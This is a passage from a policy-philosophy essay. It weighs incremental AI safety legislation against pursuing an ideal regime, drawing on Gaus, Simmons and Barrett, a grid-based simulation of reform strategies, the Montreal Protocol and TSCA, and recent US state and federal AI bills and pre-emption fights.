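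Nobody can check every combination in advance. Three rules have 8 possible combinations, 10 have 1,024, and 20 have more than a million. Barrett, following the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, adds that forecasts become less reliable the more an arrangement differs from any that exists, because an error about one feature leads to errors about the features connected with it. This problem is worse for someone trying to identify the ideal regime, which may differ from current law in almost every respect, than for someone adding one rule to laws whose effects people can already observe. The person adding one rule can still misjudge T, but she has far fewer combinations to consider and can correct her forecast when she sees what the tests do.

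## Whether steady improvement can miss the best outcome

A legislator who adds one rule at a time, and repeals any that does harm, can expect her country's laws to improve, but they may stop improving well short of the best laws the country could have had. Simmons raised this objection against Sen, using Sen's own comparison with mountains. Someone who wants to reach the highest summit should not just climb the nearest slope, since it may lead to the top of a lower mountain.

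### Simmons on transitions

Simmons defends Rawls's idea that an ideal sets the goal of reform. *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (Hendrix 2010) describes four tests that Simmons takes from Rawls. A policy must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective, and it should address more grievous injustices before lesser ones. Simmons adds that "effective" means effective as part of a strategy for removing all of a society's injustices, so a reform that removes one injustice can still fail the test. Sometimes people should even choose a policy that is morally worse in the short term, because the alternative would permanently block further progress.

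Suppose the legislator could replace the private auditors in A, the audit bill, with public inspectors at the same burden. A gives 4 points of protection. The inspectors would give only 3 for the first five years, because they would know less than the auditors. After that they would give 6, because they would have learned the job and could use secret government information. Suppose also that once A had passed, the audit firms would have enough money at stake to defeat any later bill for public inspectors. If the legislator compares only next year's results, she passes A and her country stays at 4, whereas Simmons's test favours the inspectors.

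The example supports Simmons's claim that an improvement can block a larger one. But as with Robeyns's two paths, the legislator can see this without knowing what the best possible regime would be.

She also needs to predict who will resist which reform, and Hendrix argues that ideal theory needs a theory of power to help with this. He contrasts three accounts of what stands in the way of justice. On a view he associates with Mill, the main obstacle is old, unexamined ideas. For Marx it is the economic arrangements that produce those ideas, and for Foucault it is the way social institutions and accepted knowledge sustain one another. The incident reports required by R might change the minds of the legislator's colleagues if they oppose public inspectors out of habit, but will probably change little if they oppose them because audit firms pay for their campaigns. Two people with the same ideal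 regime could therefore disagree about whether to begin with R. Hendrix suggests that even if ideals come first logically, reformers may do best to begin with the injustices they already know how to reduce.

### Local peaks and Gaus's choice

In the example, A is a local peak because any small change from it makes things worse, including hiring the first inexperienced inspectors, even though a larger change would lead to a better arrangement. Whether A is a local peak depends on how much a legislature can change at once. If it could hire a full team of experienced inspectors from abroad, it could go from 4 to 6 in one step, and A would no longer be a local peak.

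Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, argues that reformers will almost certainly meet local peaks, because the justice of one institution depends on which others are in place. They then face what he calls "The Choice" between local improvements and the global optimum. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), in *Cosmos + Taxis*, quotes his description of the first option as "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice". The ideal is less certain, because people may never reach it and it may turn out not to be the best.

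Gaus thinks people have reliable knowledge only of societies fairly similar to their own, which he calls the Neighbourhood Constraint. One reason is that errors spread between connected institutions. Barrett points out that economists can correct their model if a higher minimum wage doesn't cause the unemployment they predicted, but nobody can correct a model of a society that has never existed. Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of being right about each new rule, independently of the others. If there are three new rules, she has a 73% chance of being right about all of them, but if there are ten, her chance falls to 35%. If one mistake makes the next more likely to matter, the forecast for ten rules may be far off.

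Diversity helps a society look for the ideal only up to a point. According to the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, people in a homogeneous society can picture few alternatives to it, while people in a diverse society can picture more but disagree about what the ideal is.

The Choice doesn't arise with every decision, since the best next step may also lead towards the best outcome. Passing R could improve matters now and train the staff that a later inspectorate would need. Philosophers have disagreed for years, mostly without numbers, about how often the two aims conflict and how much people lose by pursuing one of them.

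### A simulation of the two strategies

Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, built a computer model to compare pursuing an ideal with fixing problems as they arise. They used a model because nobody can run the best study, which would follow two groups of people for generations, alike in everything but their approach, and repeat this in many different circumstances.

Each simulated world is a grid of 33 by 33 squares. Each square represents a possible society, and neighbouring squares represent similar societies. The horizontal position might measure how many people share political power, and the vertical position how centralised the economy is. An agent that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. The researchers choose how many peaks a world has. A program then places the peaks at random, makes one of them (the ideal) higher than the rest, and gives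 the other squares values that change smoothly from one to the next. These values never change.

Agents move one square at a time, to any of the eight squares around them. A problem-solving agent moves to the most valuable of the eight, and stops when none is better than the square it is on. An ideal-oriented agent considers only the three of those eight that are closest to the ideal, and moves to the most valuable of them. It knows where the ideal is, but it can't see beyond its next step.

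The second rule is a compromise. Simmons and Robeyns want reformers to chart whole paths to the ideal, but even on this small grid there are hundreds of millions of possible paths from most squares. At the other extreme, an agent that always took the closest square couldn't step around a bad one directly in front of it. For comparison, the researchers added agents that wander at random, with a 10% chance of stopping at each turn unless they have reached the ideal.

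In the first experiment, agents could enter every square. The researchers created 500 worlds for each odd number of peaks from 1 to 19 and put 250 agents of each type at random starting points in every world, for a total of 1.25 million agents of each type. In the second, they used 65,000 worlds and 16.25 million agents of each type, and randomly deleted between 3% and 39% of the squares to represent societies that nobody could bring about in practice. An ideal-oriented agent still considered the three squares closest to the ideal, so it got stuck if all three were missing.

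| Measure | Problem-solving, no obstacles | Ideal-oriented, no obstacles | Problem-solving, obstacles | Ideal-oriented, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that reached the ideal | 35% | 100% | 31% | 67% |
| Average final value, as a share of the ideal's | 73% | 100% | 70% | 79% |
| Average final value of agents that fell short | about 58% | none fell short | 56% | 37% |
| Steps that led downward | 0% | 17% | 0% | 19% |
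| Share of the path below the starting value | 0% | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Agents that stopped below their starting value | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

Hankins and colleagues do not report the 58% figure. They describe 73% as the average value of the lesser peaks where problem solvers got stuck, but by their definition, that average also includes the 35% who reached the ideal. For the overall average to be 73%, the rest must have averaged about 58%. Those who got stuck therefore ended up further below the ideal than the paper's wording suggests.

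How far problem solvers fell short of the ideal depended on the landscape. With a single peak, 54% reached the ideal and the average final value was 59% of the ideal's, which implies that those who failed ended at only about 11%. They had stopped on flat ground, where no neighbouring square was any better. With nine or more peaks, only about 29% reached the ideal, but the rest were more likely to find another fairly high peak, and their average final value was about 69%.

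In the first experiment, ideal-oriented agents always reached the best outcome, but about one step in six took them downward, and they spent about an eighth of the journey below their starting value. If each step takes a generation, roughly one generation in eight would live in a worse society than the one that began the reforms. Averaged over the whole journey, the two strategies produced almost the same value. The study counts downward steps but doesn't measure their size, so it can't distinguish a series of small declines from a disaster.

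Obstacles hurt the ideal-oriented strategy much more than they hurt problem solving. With 6% of the squares missing, 98% of ideal-oriented agents still reached the ideal. That fell to 77% with 18% missing, and to only 39% with about a third missing. Those that failed also ended up lower than the problem solvers that failed. The share of problem solvers reaching the ideal fell more gradually, from 32% with 3% of squares missing to 18% with 39% missing.

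Some of the successful paths also involved repeated losses. In a sample of 100 ideal-oriented paths from the second experiment, 78 reached the ideal, but 32 of these took more than three downward steps. On those 32 paths, about a third of the steps led downward, and about a third were below the starting value.

The researchers sum up the second experiment as a choice between two lotteries. A problem solver has about one chance in three of reaching the ideal without setbacks, and otherwise stops at about half the ideal's value. An ideal-oriented reformer has a 40% chance of reaching the ideal with occasional setbacks and a 26% chance of reaching it after long and serious ones. In the remaining third of cases, she stops at around 40% of the ideal's value, and possibly below 10%. The researchers add that a problem solver never ends below 30%, but this floor is unreliable because it comes from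 a sample of 100 paths in which problem solvers who fell short of the ideal did much better than in the full results.

Someone who cared only about the average final value would choose the ideal-oriented lottery, which averages 79% compared with 70% for the other, while someone who refused to risk leaving people worse off than they are now would choose the other. The researchers say their model can't show which lottery is better, and that it would be "a fool's errand" to say how the strategies would perform in actual conditions. They call the first experiment extremely generous to ideals, since its agents know exactly where the ideal is, it never moves, and nothing blocks the way. The second experiment removes only the last of these advantages.

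Both strategies are also more rigid than real reformers. An ideal-oriented agent gives up when the three squares ahead are missing, even if a short detour would take it past them. Hankins and colleagues consider letting it choose among the nearest available squares. But it might then move sideways or backwards, and they doubt this would still count as pursuing an ideal. A problem-solving agent stops as soon as no single step helps, while a real legislature might try two changes together. The percentages describe these two simple rules, and a legislator who can look two steps ahead should get stuck less often than either.

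Barrett had already found a problem with earlier models of this kind, which also applies here. The models assume that a society becomes easier to reach as one's own becomes more like it, but a country may have to become less like its ideal to reach it. For example, a country whose ideal has many competing audit firms might first need a single public inspectorate to train their staff.

### Institutions that are good at improving

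Barrett agrees with Simmons that solving one problem at a time can set back larger gains, and with Gaus that nobody knows enough to pursue the ideal instead. Both conclusions follow from what Barrett calls transitional complexity, meaning that one reform affects which reforms can come later. This differs from combinatorial complexity, where institutions change each other's effects. For example, opening a country's borders could reduce public support for creating generous welfare programmes later. Reforms can also create interest groups that protect them from further change, or provoke a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did.

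To pursue an ideal sensibly, people would need to know which arrangements are feasible, which of those is the most just, and which steps today would make that arrangement more likely or bring it about sooner. Barrett thinks they can't know any of these things confidently enough to justify giving up an improvement now. Forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they reach and the further they depart from the status quo, because each prediction depends on earlier ones and inventions like the printing press and the internet overturn them.

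Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that whether an outcome is feasible depends on the resources people could build up, including money, technology, working institutions and the motivation to use them. People can convert one kind of resource into another or invest it. For example, a government might use scarce political will to build a better institution now so that cooperation is easier later. What a country can eventually achieve therefore depends on a long series of such investments, and Wiens concludes that we can't reasonably expect long-term ideals to guide us to the best feasible outcome.

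Barrett proposes that reformers ask how "progressive" their institutions are, meaning how quickly and reliably those institutions will keep improving. When a reform that would help now conflicts with one that would make later improvements easier, he thinks reformers should weigh the two against each other, a comparison that doesn't involve measuring how far either is from the ideal.

Progressive institutions have to allow many kinds of experiment, which is a reason to be wary of policies that are hard to reverse or that hand control to an interest group. They also need a way to keep reforms that work and drop those that don't. A good solution should stay in place for as long as it remains one, so Barrett does not aim to stop rules from ever becoming permanent. Finally, people have to learn from the results, so someone must monitor and record each experiment and find out what other countries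 have tried. Barrett notes that politicians have reasons to resist this, because they oversell their reforms to pass them and then don't want anyone to measure the results.

He describes two ways to organise the experiments. A democracy can try a reform, study it and vote on whether to keep it, or several jurisdictions can try different rules at the same time and copy whatever works. The legislator could use the second method to test public inspectors by letting one region hire them while the others keep private auditors. After some years she would know whether the inspectors get better with practice. But the result might not apply to the whole country if the most dangerous developers had moved to the regions with private auditors.

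A critic could ask why the most progressive institutions would be any easier to identify than the most just ones. Barrett answers that nobody needs to identify them, because people can look for faults in the way their institutions learn and correct those, just as problem solvers correct injustices. For example, R could require the reporting office to publish how many incidents it missed, and the legislator could see that this was an improvement without imagining a perfect reporting office.

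Barrett's approach makes it easier to leave a local peak, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. A country that monitors its auditors carefully might learn that they deserve exactly 4 points and still refuse to drop to 3 for five years. Barrett allows short-term losses for the sake of learning or flexibility. He claims that this works better than the alternatives, but he doesn't guarantee the best result. He bases his claim on the limits of prediction and doesn't test it. A simulated agent that followed his advice would be a useful addition to the other two.

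### Ideals that people revise

Defenders of ideals can accept much of this and treat their ideals as provisional. Herzog (2012), in *Ideal and Non-ideal Theory and the Problem of Knowledge*, points out that ideal theories often assume knowledge that real people lack, because they cannot get it in principle or in practice, or have moral reasons not to use it. For example, an ideal AI regime might assume that inspectors know about every dangerous experiment. If they could find out only by reading all researchers' private messages, citizens might rightly refuse to allow it. Herzog argues that since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, gaps in knowledge can require revising the ideal itself.

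Carroll (2021) goes further in *Dynamic Ideal Theory*, a dissertation that Simmons supervised. He argues that a static ideal is inadequate, partly because theorists know too little and partly because the social world is always changing. He wants to keep ideal theory but make it dynamic.

In the simulation, an agent might treat the best square it can see as its provisional ideal, and replace that target as it moves and sees more. Hankins and colleagues leave this strategy for later research. They point out that a chain of such targets can lead away from the true ideal, which makes it less clear that the strategy is still ideal-oriented.

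A provisional ideal can lead to a different decision than the hypotheses that Anderson and Barrett recommend, though the two may sound alike. A legislator who thinks trained inspectors are the best arrangement within reach has a reason to accept five worse years, whereas the simulated problem solver would never accept a decline. If the inspectors are no better after three years, she can change her mind, which someone committed to a fixed ideal would find harder. But by then she has accepted three bad years and may have gained nothing from them. If she revises her goal often enough, she could go through such losses repeatedly and never pursue one goal long enough to benefit.

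Her target is also a single improvement she can describe, a few years away, rather than the ideal regime Simmons had in mind. She could abandon it without having any view about treaties or courts.

### Where AI regulation differs

Wiens (2017), writing about Gaus's book, warns that a metaphor can hide parts of a subject when people let it define the subject instead of using it as a tool. The simulation fixes the value of each society before the agents set out, just as mountains stay in place, and it lets the agents take as many steps as they need. Both assumptions fit AI regulation poorly.

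The value of an AI rule can change while the rule stays the same, because the systems it covers become more capable. For example, a duty to test whether models can break into computers doesn't need a containment rule alongside it until some model has that ability. A regime that was a local peak may therefore become a poor place to stop within a few years, and the ideal regime may change before anyone reaches it. The inspectors who were expected to give 6 points of protection might give only 3 if they had spent five years learning to examine systems that nobody builds any more.

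Rapid change in AI systems weakens the case for a fixed ideal, and also for small, tested improvements. A five-year experiment may produce reliable results about systems that developers have since replaced. Barrett's advice to keep rules easy to change becomes more valuable, as long as officials can learn about new systems faster than developers change them.

There may also be too little time to make up a temporary loss. Suppose the legislator adds up protection year by year. After five years, the inspectors are 5 points behind the auditors. They then gain 2 points a year, so they catch up seven and a half years from the start. If there is only an even chance that they will ever reach 6, and otherwise they stay at 3, their expected gain after the fifth year is half a point a year, and their expected total catches up fifteen years from the start. If the most dangerous systems are likely to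 arrive within five years, she should choose the auditors, even if she is certain that trained inspectors would eventually be better. Adding up the years may even overrate the inspectors, because a catastrophe in the third year could leave no later years in which to make up the loss.

However, a short deadline doesn't always favour the nearest improvement. If private auditors could never prevent the catastrophe but trained inspectors could, the legislator might have to start training inspectors at once, or hire experienced ones at whatever price they asked. She would have to estimate how long the training takes and how soon the danger will come, neither of which she could learn from a description of the ideal regime.

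Barrett's method is also difficult to apply to AI because he rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who haven't agreed to bear them. Trying a weak safety rule to see whether a catastrophe follows would be such an experiment. Legislators can safely run experiments on how quickly companies report incidents or how many planted flaws inspectors find, but they then have to judge how much they can learn from those results about the danger they can't test.

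## Whether weak AI laws lead to stronger ones or block them

Legislators about to pass a weak safety law such as R, the reporting bill, can look at earlier laws for evidence of whether it will lead to a stronger one. Some weak first measures grew into strong ones, while others stayed weak for decades. Two environmental measures make a useful comparison because both began as compromises but turned out very differently.

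### From partial cuts to a phase-out

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's history, *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, governments signed a convention on the problem in 1985 that required no concrete action. In 1987 they added the Montreal Protocol, which required concrete action.

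The first step was modest. The original text, in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries had to freeze their use of CFCs and later halve it, but they only had to freeze their use of halons. Developing countries that used very little of these chemicals could wait ten years longer.

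But governments also agreed on a way to revise the limits. They had to review the limits with the help of expert panels in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Each country also had to report its production, imports and exports every year. If a review supported deeper cuts but governments could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption could adopt them. The cuts then bound every member, including those that had voted against them.

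| Year of agreement | Limit on developed countries' CFC consumption, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| 1992 | Zero from 1996 |

After 1987, new data showed that the damage to the ozone layer was worse than scientists had expected. Governments used the first review to replace the partial cuts with a phase-out. UNEP's *Annex I* (1990), which contains the new schedule, also committed them to another review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, and that year they brought the end date forward by four years. The 1987 limits would have let developed countries use almost six times their 1986 amount over the ten years from 1996, while the 1992 limits allowed them almost none. UNEP has since confirmed the phase-out of nearly 99% of the banned substances, and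 EPA expects the ozone layer to heal fully around the middle of this century.

The 1987 treaty offers some support for the target view. Its preamble gives "the ultimate objective of their elimination" as the reason for controlling emissions, subject to scientific, technical and economic considerations. Governments that had already accepted this goal may have found it easier to vote for elimination three years later. But the goal was simply zero emissions, with no date or description of the institutions that would govern chemicals best, so it was more like a safety threshold than an ideal regime. Governments also later regulated chemicals that the goal did not mention. Industries replaced CFCs with chemicals called HFCs, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members extended the treaty to cover those too.

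### Forty years with a weak chemicals law

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) grew out of a more ambitious plan, which McLean (2020), in *Three Years After*, traces to a 1971 report by the Nixon administration's Council on Environmental Quality. The council wanted a "systematic and comprehensive approach" that would follow dangerous chemicals from extraction to disposal and protect people before the damage was done. Congress argued over several bills for five years, and a Senate committee endorsed much the same aims just before the law passed.

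Under TSCA, companies had to notify EPA before they sold a new chemical, but the law was much more lenient about chemicals already on the market. Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that about 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979. The law set no timetable for examining them, and companies could keep selling them in the meantime. EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. EPA often lacked the data to show either, and it wanted the tests in order to get that data.

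GAO found in 1994 that EPA had reviewed the risks of only about 2% of the 62,000 chemicals. By 2009, according to Stephenson, EPA had required tests for about 200 chemicals and restricted five existing ones.

The worst setback was a court ruling. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, EPA banned most asbestos products. TSCA allowed EPA to use only the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk to a reasonable level. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban because EPA had compared only two options, no further regulation and no asbestos production, and had not ruled out better options in between. The court also thought the ban cost far too much for each life saved, and pointed out that some asbestos substitutes cause cancer too. As McLean recounts, EPA did not complete another rule restricting an existing chemical under that part of the law until 2019.

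The "least burdensome" test shows how requiring the best option can protect a bad status quo, though the court may have been right about some asbestos products. EPA had to show that its rule improved on current law, which is hard enough, and also that no milder rule would be adequate. If the legislator writes a similar test into R, her reporting office may spend years comparing alternatives before it can require anything.

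Congress knew TSCA was failing. GAO criticised it repeatedly, and EPA published principles for a stronger law in 2009. A few years later, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* estimated that EPA would need at least ten years to assess just the 83 chemicals on its priority list. By 2012 Senator Frank Lautenberg had introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses.

The deadlock seems to have broken because states began to pass their own chemical laws. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* links the growing momentum for reform to these laws, which showed how dissatisfied people were and raised fears of a fragmented system. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, gives a similar account in *2016 Amendments to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, criticizing a confusing "patchwork" and citing waning public confidence in EPA's assessments.

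The House passed the overhaul by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it in June 2016, almost forty years after the original law. EPA's *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* lists the main changes, including steady funding and enforceable deadlines for evaluating existing chemicals. EPA also no longer considers costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. States lost some of their power in return. Toxic-Free Future, a campaign group, objects to that loss in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026) but concedes that states can still take the lead on many chemicals.

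The people who planned TSCA had a much fuller picture of good regulation than the Montreal negotiators did, but the law was still weak for forty years. The 2016 reformers mostly fixed parts that had visibly failed, such as the lack of deadlines, much as the problem-solving view recommends.

### How much the comparison proves

TSCA failed with most chemicals, but it may have helped to prepare the Montreal Protocol, which succeeded. In 1978, long before the asbestos case, EPA used TSCA to ban CFCs as propellants in spray cans, and the protocol's preamble mentions earlier national controls on CFCs. It is therefore too simple to count Montreal as evidence for small steps and TSCA as evidence against them.

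We also don't know whether TSCA blocked a better law. If Congress had passed nothing in 1976, it might have passed a stronger law in 1980, or no law on industrial chemicals for another twenty years. The 62,000 chemicals would have stayed on sale until somebody acted, and EPA would not have had TSCA's power to review the roughly 21,000 that companies added by 2009.

There are other explanations for the difference. The treaty began with eight substances and TSCA with tens of thousands. Treaty members also had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Governments that already wanted to get rid of CFCs were probably also more willing to accept binding reviews. If so, the review clause was partly a result of their wish to get rid of CFCs, and adding the same clause to a law that powerful companies oppose might achieve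 much less.

### From SB 1047 to a federal bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of his reasons was the complacency argument against partial measures, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that resembles R. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't have to hire auditors.

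New York and Illinois now also have safety laws for frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and later state laws brought back audits. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require safety plans, incident reports and outside review nationwide (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

So far this looks more like Montreal than TSCA. SB 53 gave other legislatures a text to copy and extend, and there is little sign that they thought it had solved the problem. But they may have acted for other reasons. During these months AI systems became more capable and voters more worried. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The sequence also began with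 Newsom vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047. If he had signed it, California might have had audits sooner, or the law might have provoked enough opposition to get it repealed.

### Floors and ceilings

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could stop this sequence. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt at pre-emption, attached to the 2026 defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

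President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". The following March, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that the administration finds too burdensome, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. None of these is a statute, and the director of the privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president and the commission have no power to cancel state laws.

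Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable complaint about the number of rules. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Its chief economist estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

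A national law might also be stricter than most state laws. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have made the largest developers hire independent auditors every six months and give those auditors full access to records, staff and systems. In exchange, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit requirement and the ban on state regulation would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

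A pre-emption clause can by itself determine whether a partial federal law is an improvement. Suppose R gives 2 points of protection and A, the audit bill, gives 4, as in the legislator's first table. Suppose also that if Congress does nothing, some states will pass A, and their laws will cover developers responsible for 60% of the danger.

| Choice for Congress | Protection |
|---|---|
| Pass nothing | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
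| Pass R as a ceiling, so that states may not go further | 2 |
| Pass R as a floor, so that states may go further | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 |

R is better than nothing on its own. It would protect people better than inaction by Congress if it were a floor that states could exceed, but worse if it were a ceiling that stopped them from going further. Even the ceiling would be better than inaction if the states would otherwise cover less than half of the danger. To choose between these options, a member of Congress has to forecast what the states will do, but she doesn't have to know the ideal division of power between the states and the federal government.

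The FRONTIER Act may be changing from a limit on state AI laws into a minimum standard that states can exceed. The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. That month Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, published an outline that would allow stricter state laws. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet accepted the changes, and she had not released the full text.

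A federal floor would require judges to compare state laws with federal law. If a state requires audits and reports while federal law requires only reports, the state law is plainly more protective. But suppose the state requires yearly audits of every developer, and federal law requires audits of only the largest developers, twice a year. The state law covers more developers, but the federal law requires more frequent audits, so a judge would need a standard for deciding which one protects people more. Trahan could help by writing that standard into the bill.

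State laws can also become harder to remove over time, because companies hire staff to comply with them, residents come to rely on them, and members of Congress hesitate to take them away. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". But the history of TSCA suggests that as state laws multiply, companies also have more reason to support a national law, and they may offer to accept stricter rules in exchange for the states losing power.

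### Laws and promises that shrank

Not every early AI law has grown stronger. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, one of the broadest in the country, with a law that mostly requires notices. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original at the time, and no court had yet ruled. The privacy group EPIC says the change removed important safety and testing requirements.

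The European Union has both weakened and strengthened its AI Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that duties on high-risk systems will start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Many had been due to start in August 2026. The same amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Campaigners had feared that revising the Act would undo their hard-won protections, and commentators suspected pressure from the Trump administration.

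Companies can back out of safety commitments faster than governments can. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it adopted a new policy without that promise, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because the promise was voluntary, no regulator could hold the company to it. This is weak evidence about laws, but a good reason not to assume that a voluntary commitment will last until a law replaces it.

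### What pushes rules up or down

Learning was the most visible reason the Montreal Protocol grew stronger. Governments found out that the ozone layer was in worse shape than they had thought, and they had already agreed on a procedure for responding. TSCA made learning difficult because EPA needed evidence of risk before it could demand more evidence. Companies also claimed confidentiality for some of the information in about 95% of their notices on new chemicals, so state officials and researchers could not easily check for themselves.

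A new agency can push for stronger rules because its staff see where the current ones fail, as EPA's staff did with TSCA. But an agency can also become attached to the rules it already enforces, or come to serve the companies it regulates, which political scientists call capture. These cases involved a lot of lobbying, but none clearly shows capture.

Complacency is hard to observe. Congress took forty years to overhaul TSCA, though GAO kept telling it that the law did not work, so many members must have known that the problem remained. Having some law on the books may have made the problem feel less urgent, or members may have been unable to agree on a better law. Nobody can tell which from the outcome alone. A legislator who fears that R will cause complacency could have pollsters ask voters, before and after it passes, whether the government still needs to do more about AI.

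Ambitious laws may be more likely to provoke a backlash. Colorado and the EU both passed broad laws that worried many businesses, while California's narrower SB 53 was still in force in late 2026. If this pattern holds, the legislator has a reason to start with R. But a law may also survive because it requires so little that nobody bothers to fight it, and three examples are far too few to tell.

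### Can a legislature correct its mistakes later?

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser think people worry too much about getting the first law right. Some want to wait until the dangers are clearer, while others fear that waiting will let companies settle the matter by themselves. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that both sides assume there is only one chance to regulate, when legislatures can change their laws as they learn. They give the example of early steam trains, when officials worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected boilers that could explode.

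Someone who can correct her mistakes later doesn't need to know the ideal regime before she votes for a bill. This also supports Barrett's advice to choose institutions that are good at improving. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that governments tend to prefer stability, so rules usually persist even when new evidence suggests that they should change. They want regulators to gather evidence and adjust each rule throughout its life, but concede that this is difficult in practice.

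The delay matters more when the harm can't be undone. Suppose that under a weak law there is a 1% chance each year of an irreversible catastrophe. If the legislature strengthens the law after 3 years, as governments did with the Montreal limits, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about 3%. If it takes 40 years, as with TSCA, the chance is about 33%. Delay was less dangerous for the ozone layer because the damage built up gradually and the layer can heal. People who developed cancer from asbestos while Congress debated could not get their health back. Similarly, if a company releases a dangerous AI model for anyone to download, a later law can't recall every copy.

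### What a legislator can check in a bill

The legislator can't use these cases to estimate how often weak laws become strong. People remember them because something striking happened, and a fair test would also include hundreds of forgotten laws that nobody strengthened or repealed. Researchers would then have to compare similar laws with and without a given clause. The AI examples are also very recent, so several may look different in a year. She can still use the cases to learn which clauses to look for when she reads a bill, since each made a difference at least once.

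The legislator should check whether a bill has a review date and what happens if the legislature does nothing then. Under the 1987 Montreal text, the cut to 50% would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. Under TSCA, existing chemicals stayed on sale unless EPA acted. Under the American discussion draft of June 2026, audits would have ended unless Congress renewed them. If the legislator is confident that A is better than R, she could write into R that yearly audits begin in the third year unless the legislature votes against them. She would only need to rank those two bills, though she should also let experts revise the audits in case AI has changed by then.

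A pre-emption clause deserves at least as much attention, especially in a weak bill. If she can't persuade her colleagues to accept a federal floor that states can exceed, she might ask for a ceiling on state rules that expires after a few years while the reporting duties continue. The June draft would have ended both at once, so states would have regained their powers just as the federal protections disappeared.

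She should also check how the bill treats systems already in use. The Montreal limits applied to a country's total production, so old factories counted. Countries could add output from certain plants already under construction if they finished those plants by the end of 1990 and stayed under a per-person cap. TSCA in practice exempted tens of thousands of chemicals indefinitely. The EU's AI Act takes a middle course by mostly exempting high-risk systems that were on the market before its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Delaying those duties can therefore enlarge the exempt group. If R applied only to models released after it passed, companies would have a reason to keep old models in service, and the reporting office might never learn of their failures.

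Finally, she should ask whether the office can demand information before proving there is a danger. An office that receives a worrying report under R may need test results, internal messages or access to the model to find out what went wrong. If it must first show that the model is unreasonably risky, it will have the same problem EPA had with its 62,000 chemicals.

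## Whether partial measures have value if only a complete regime prevents catastrophe

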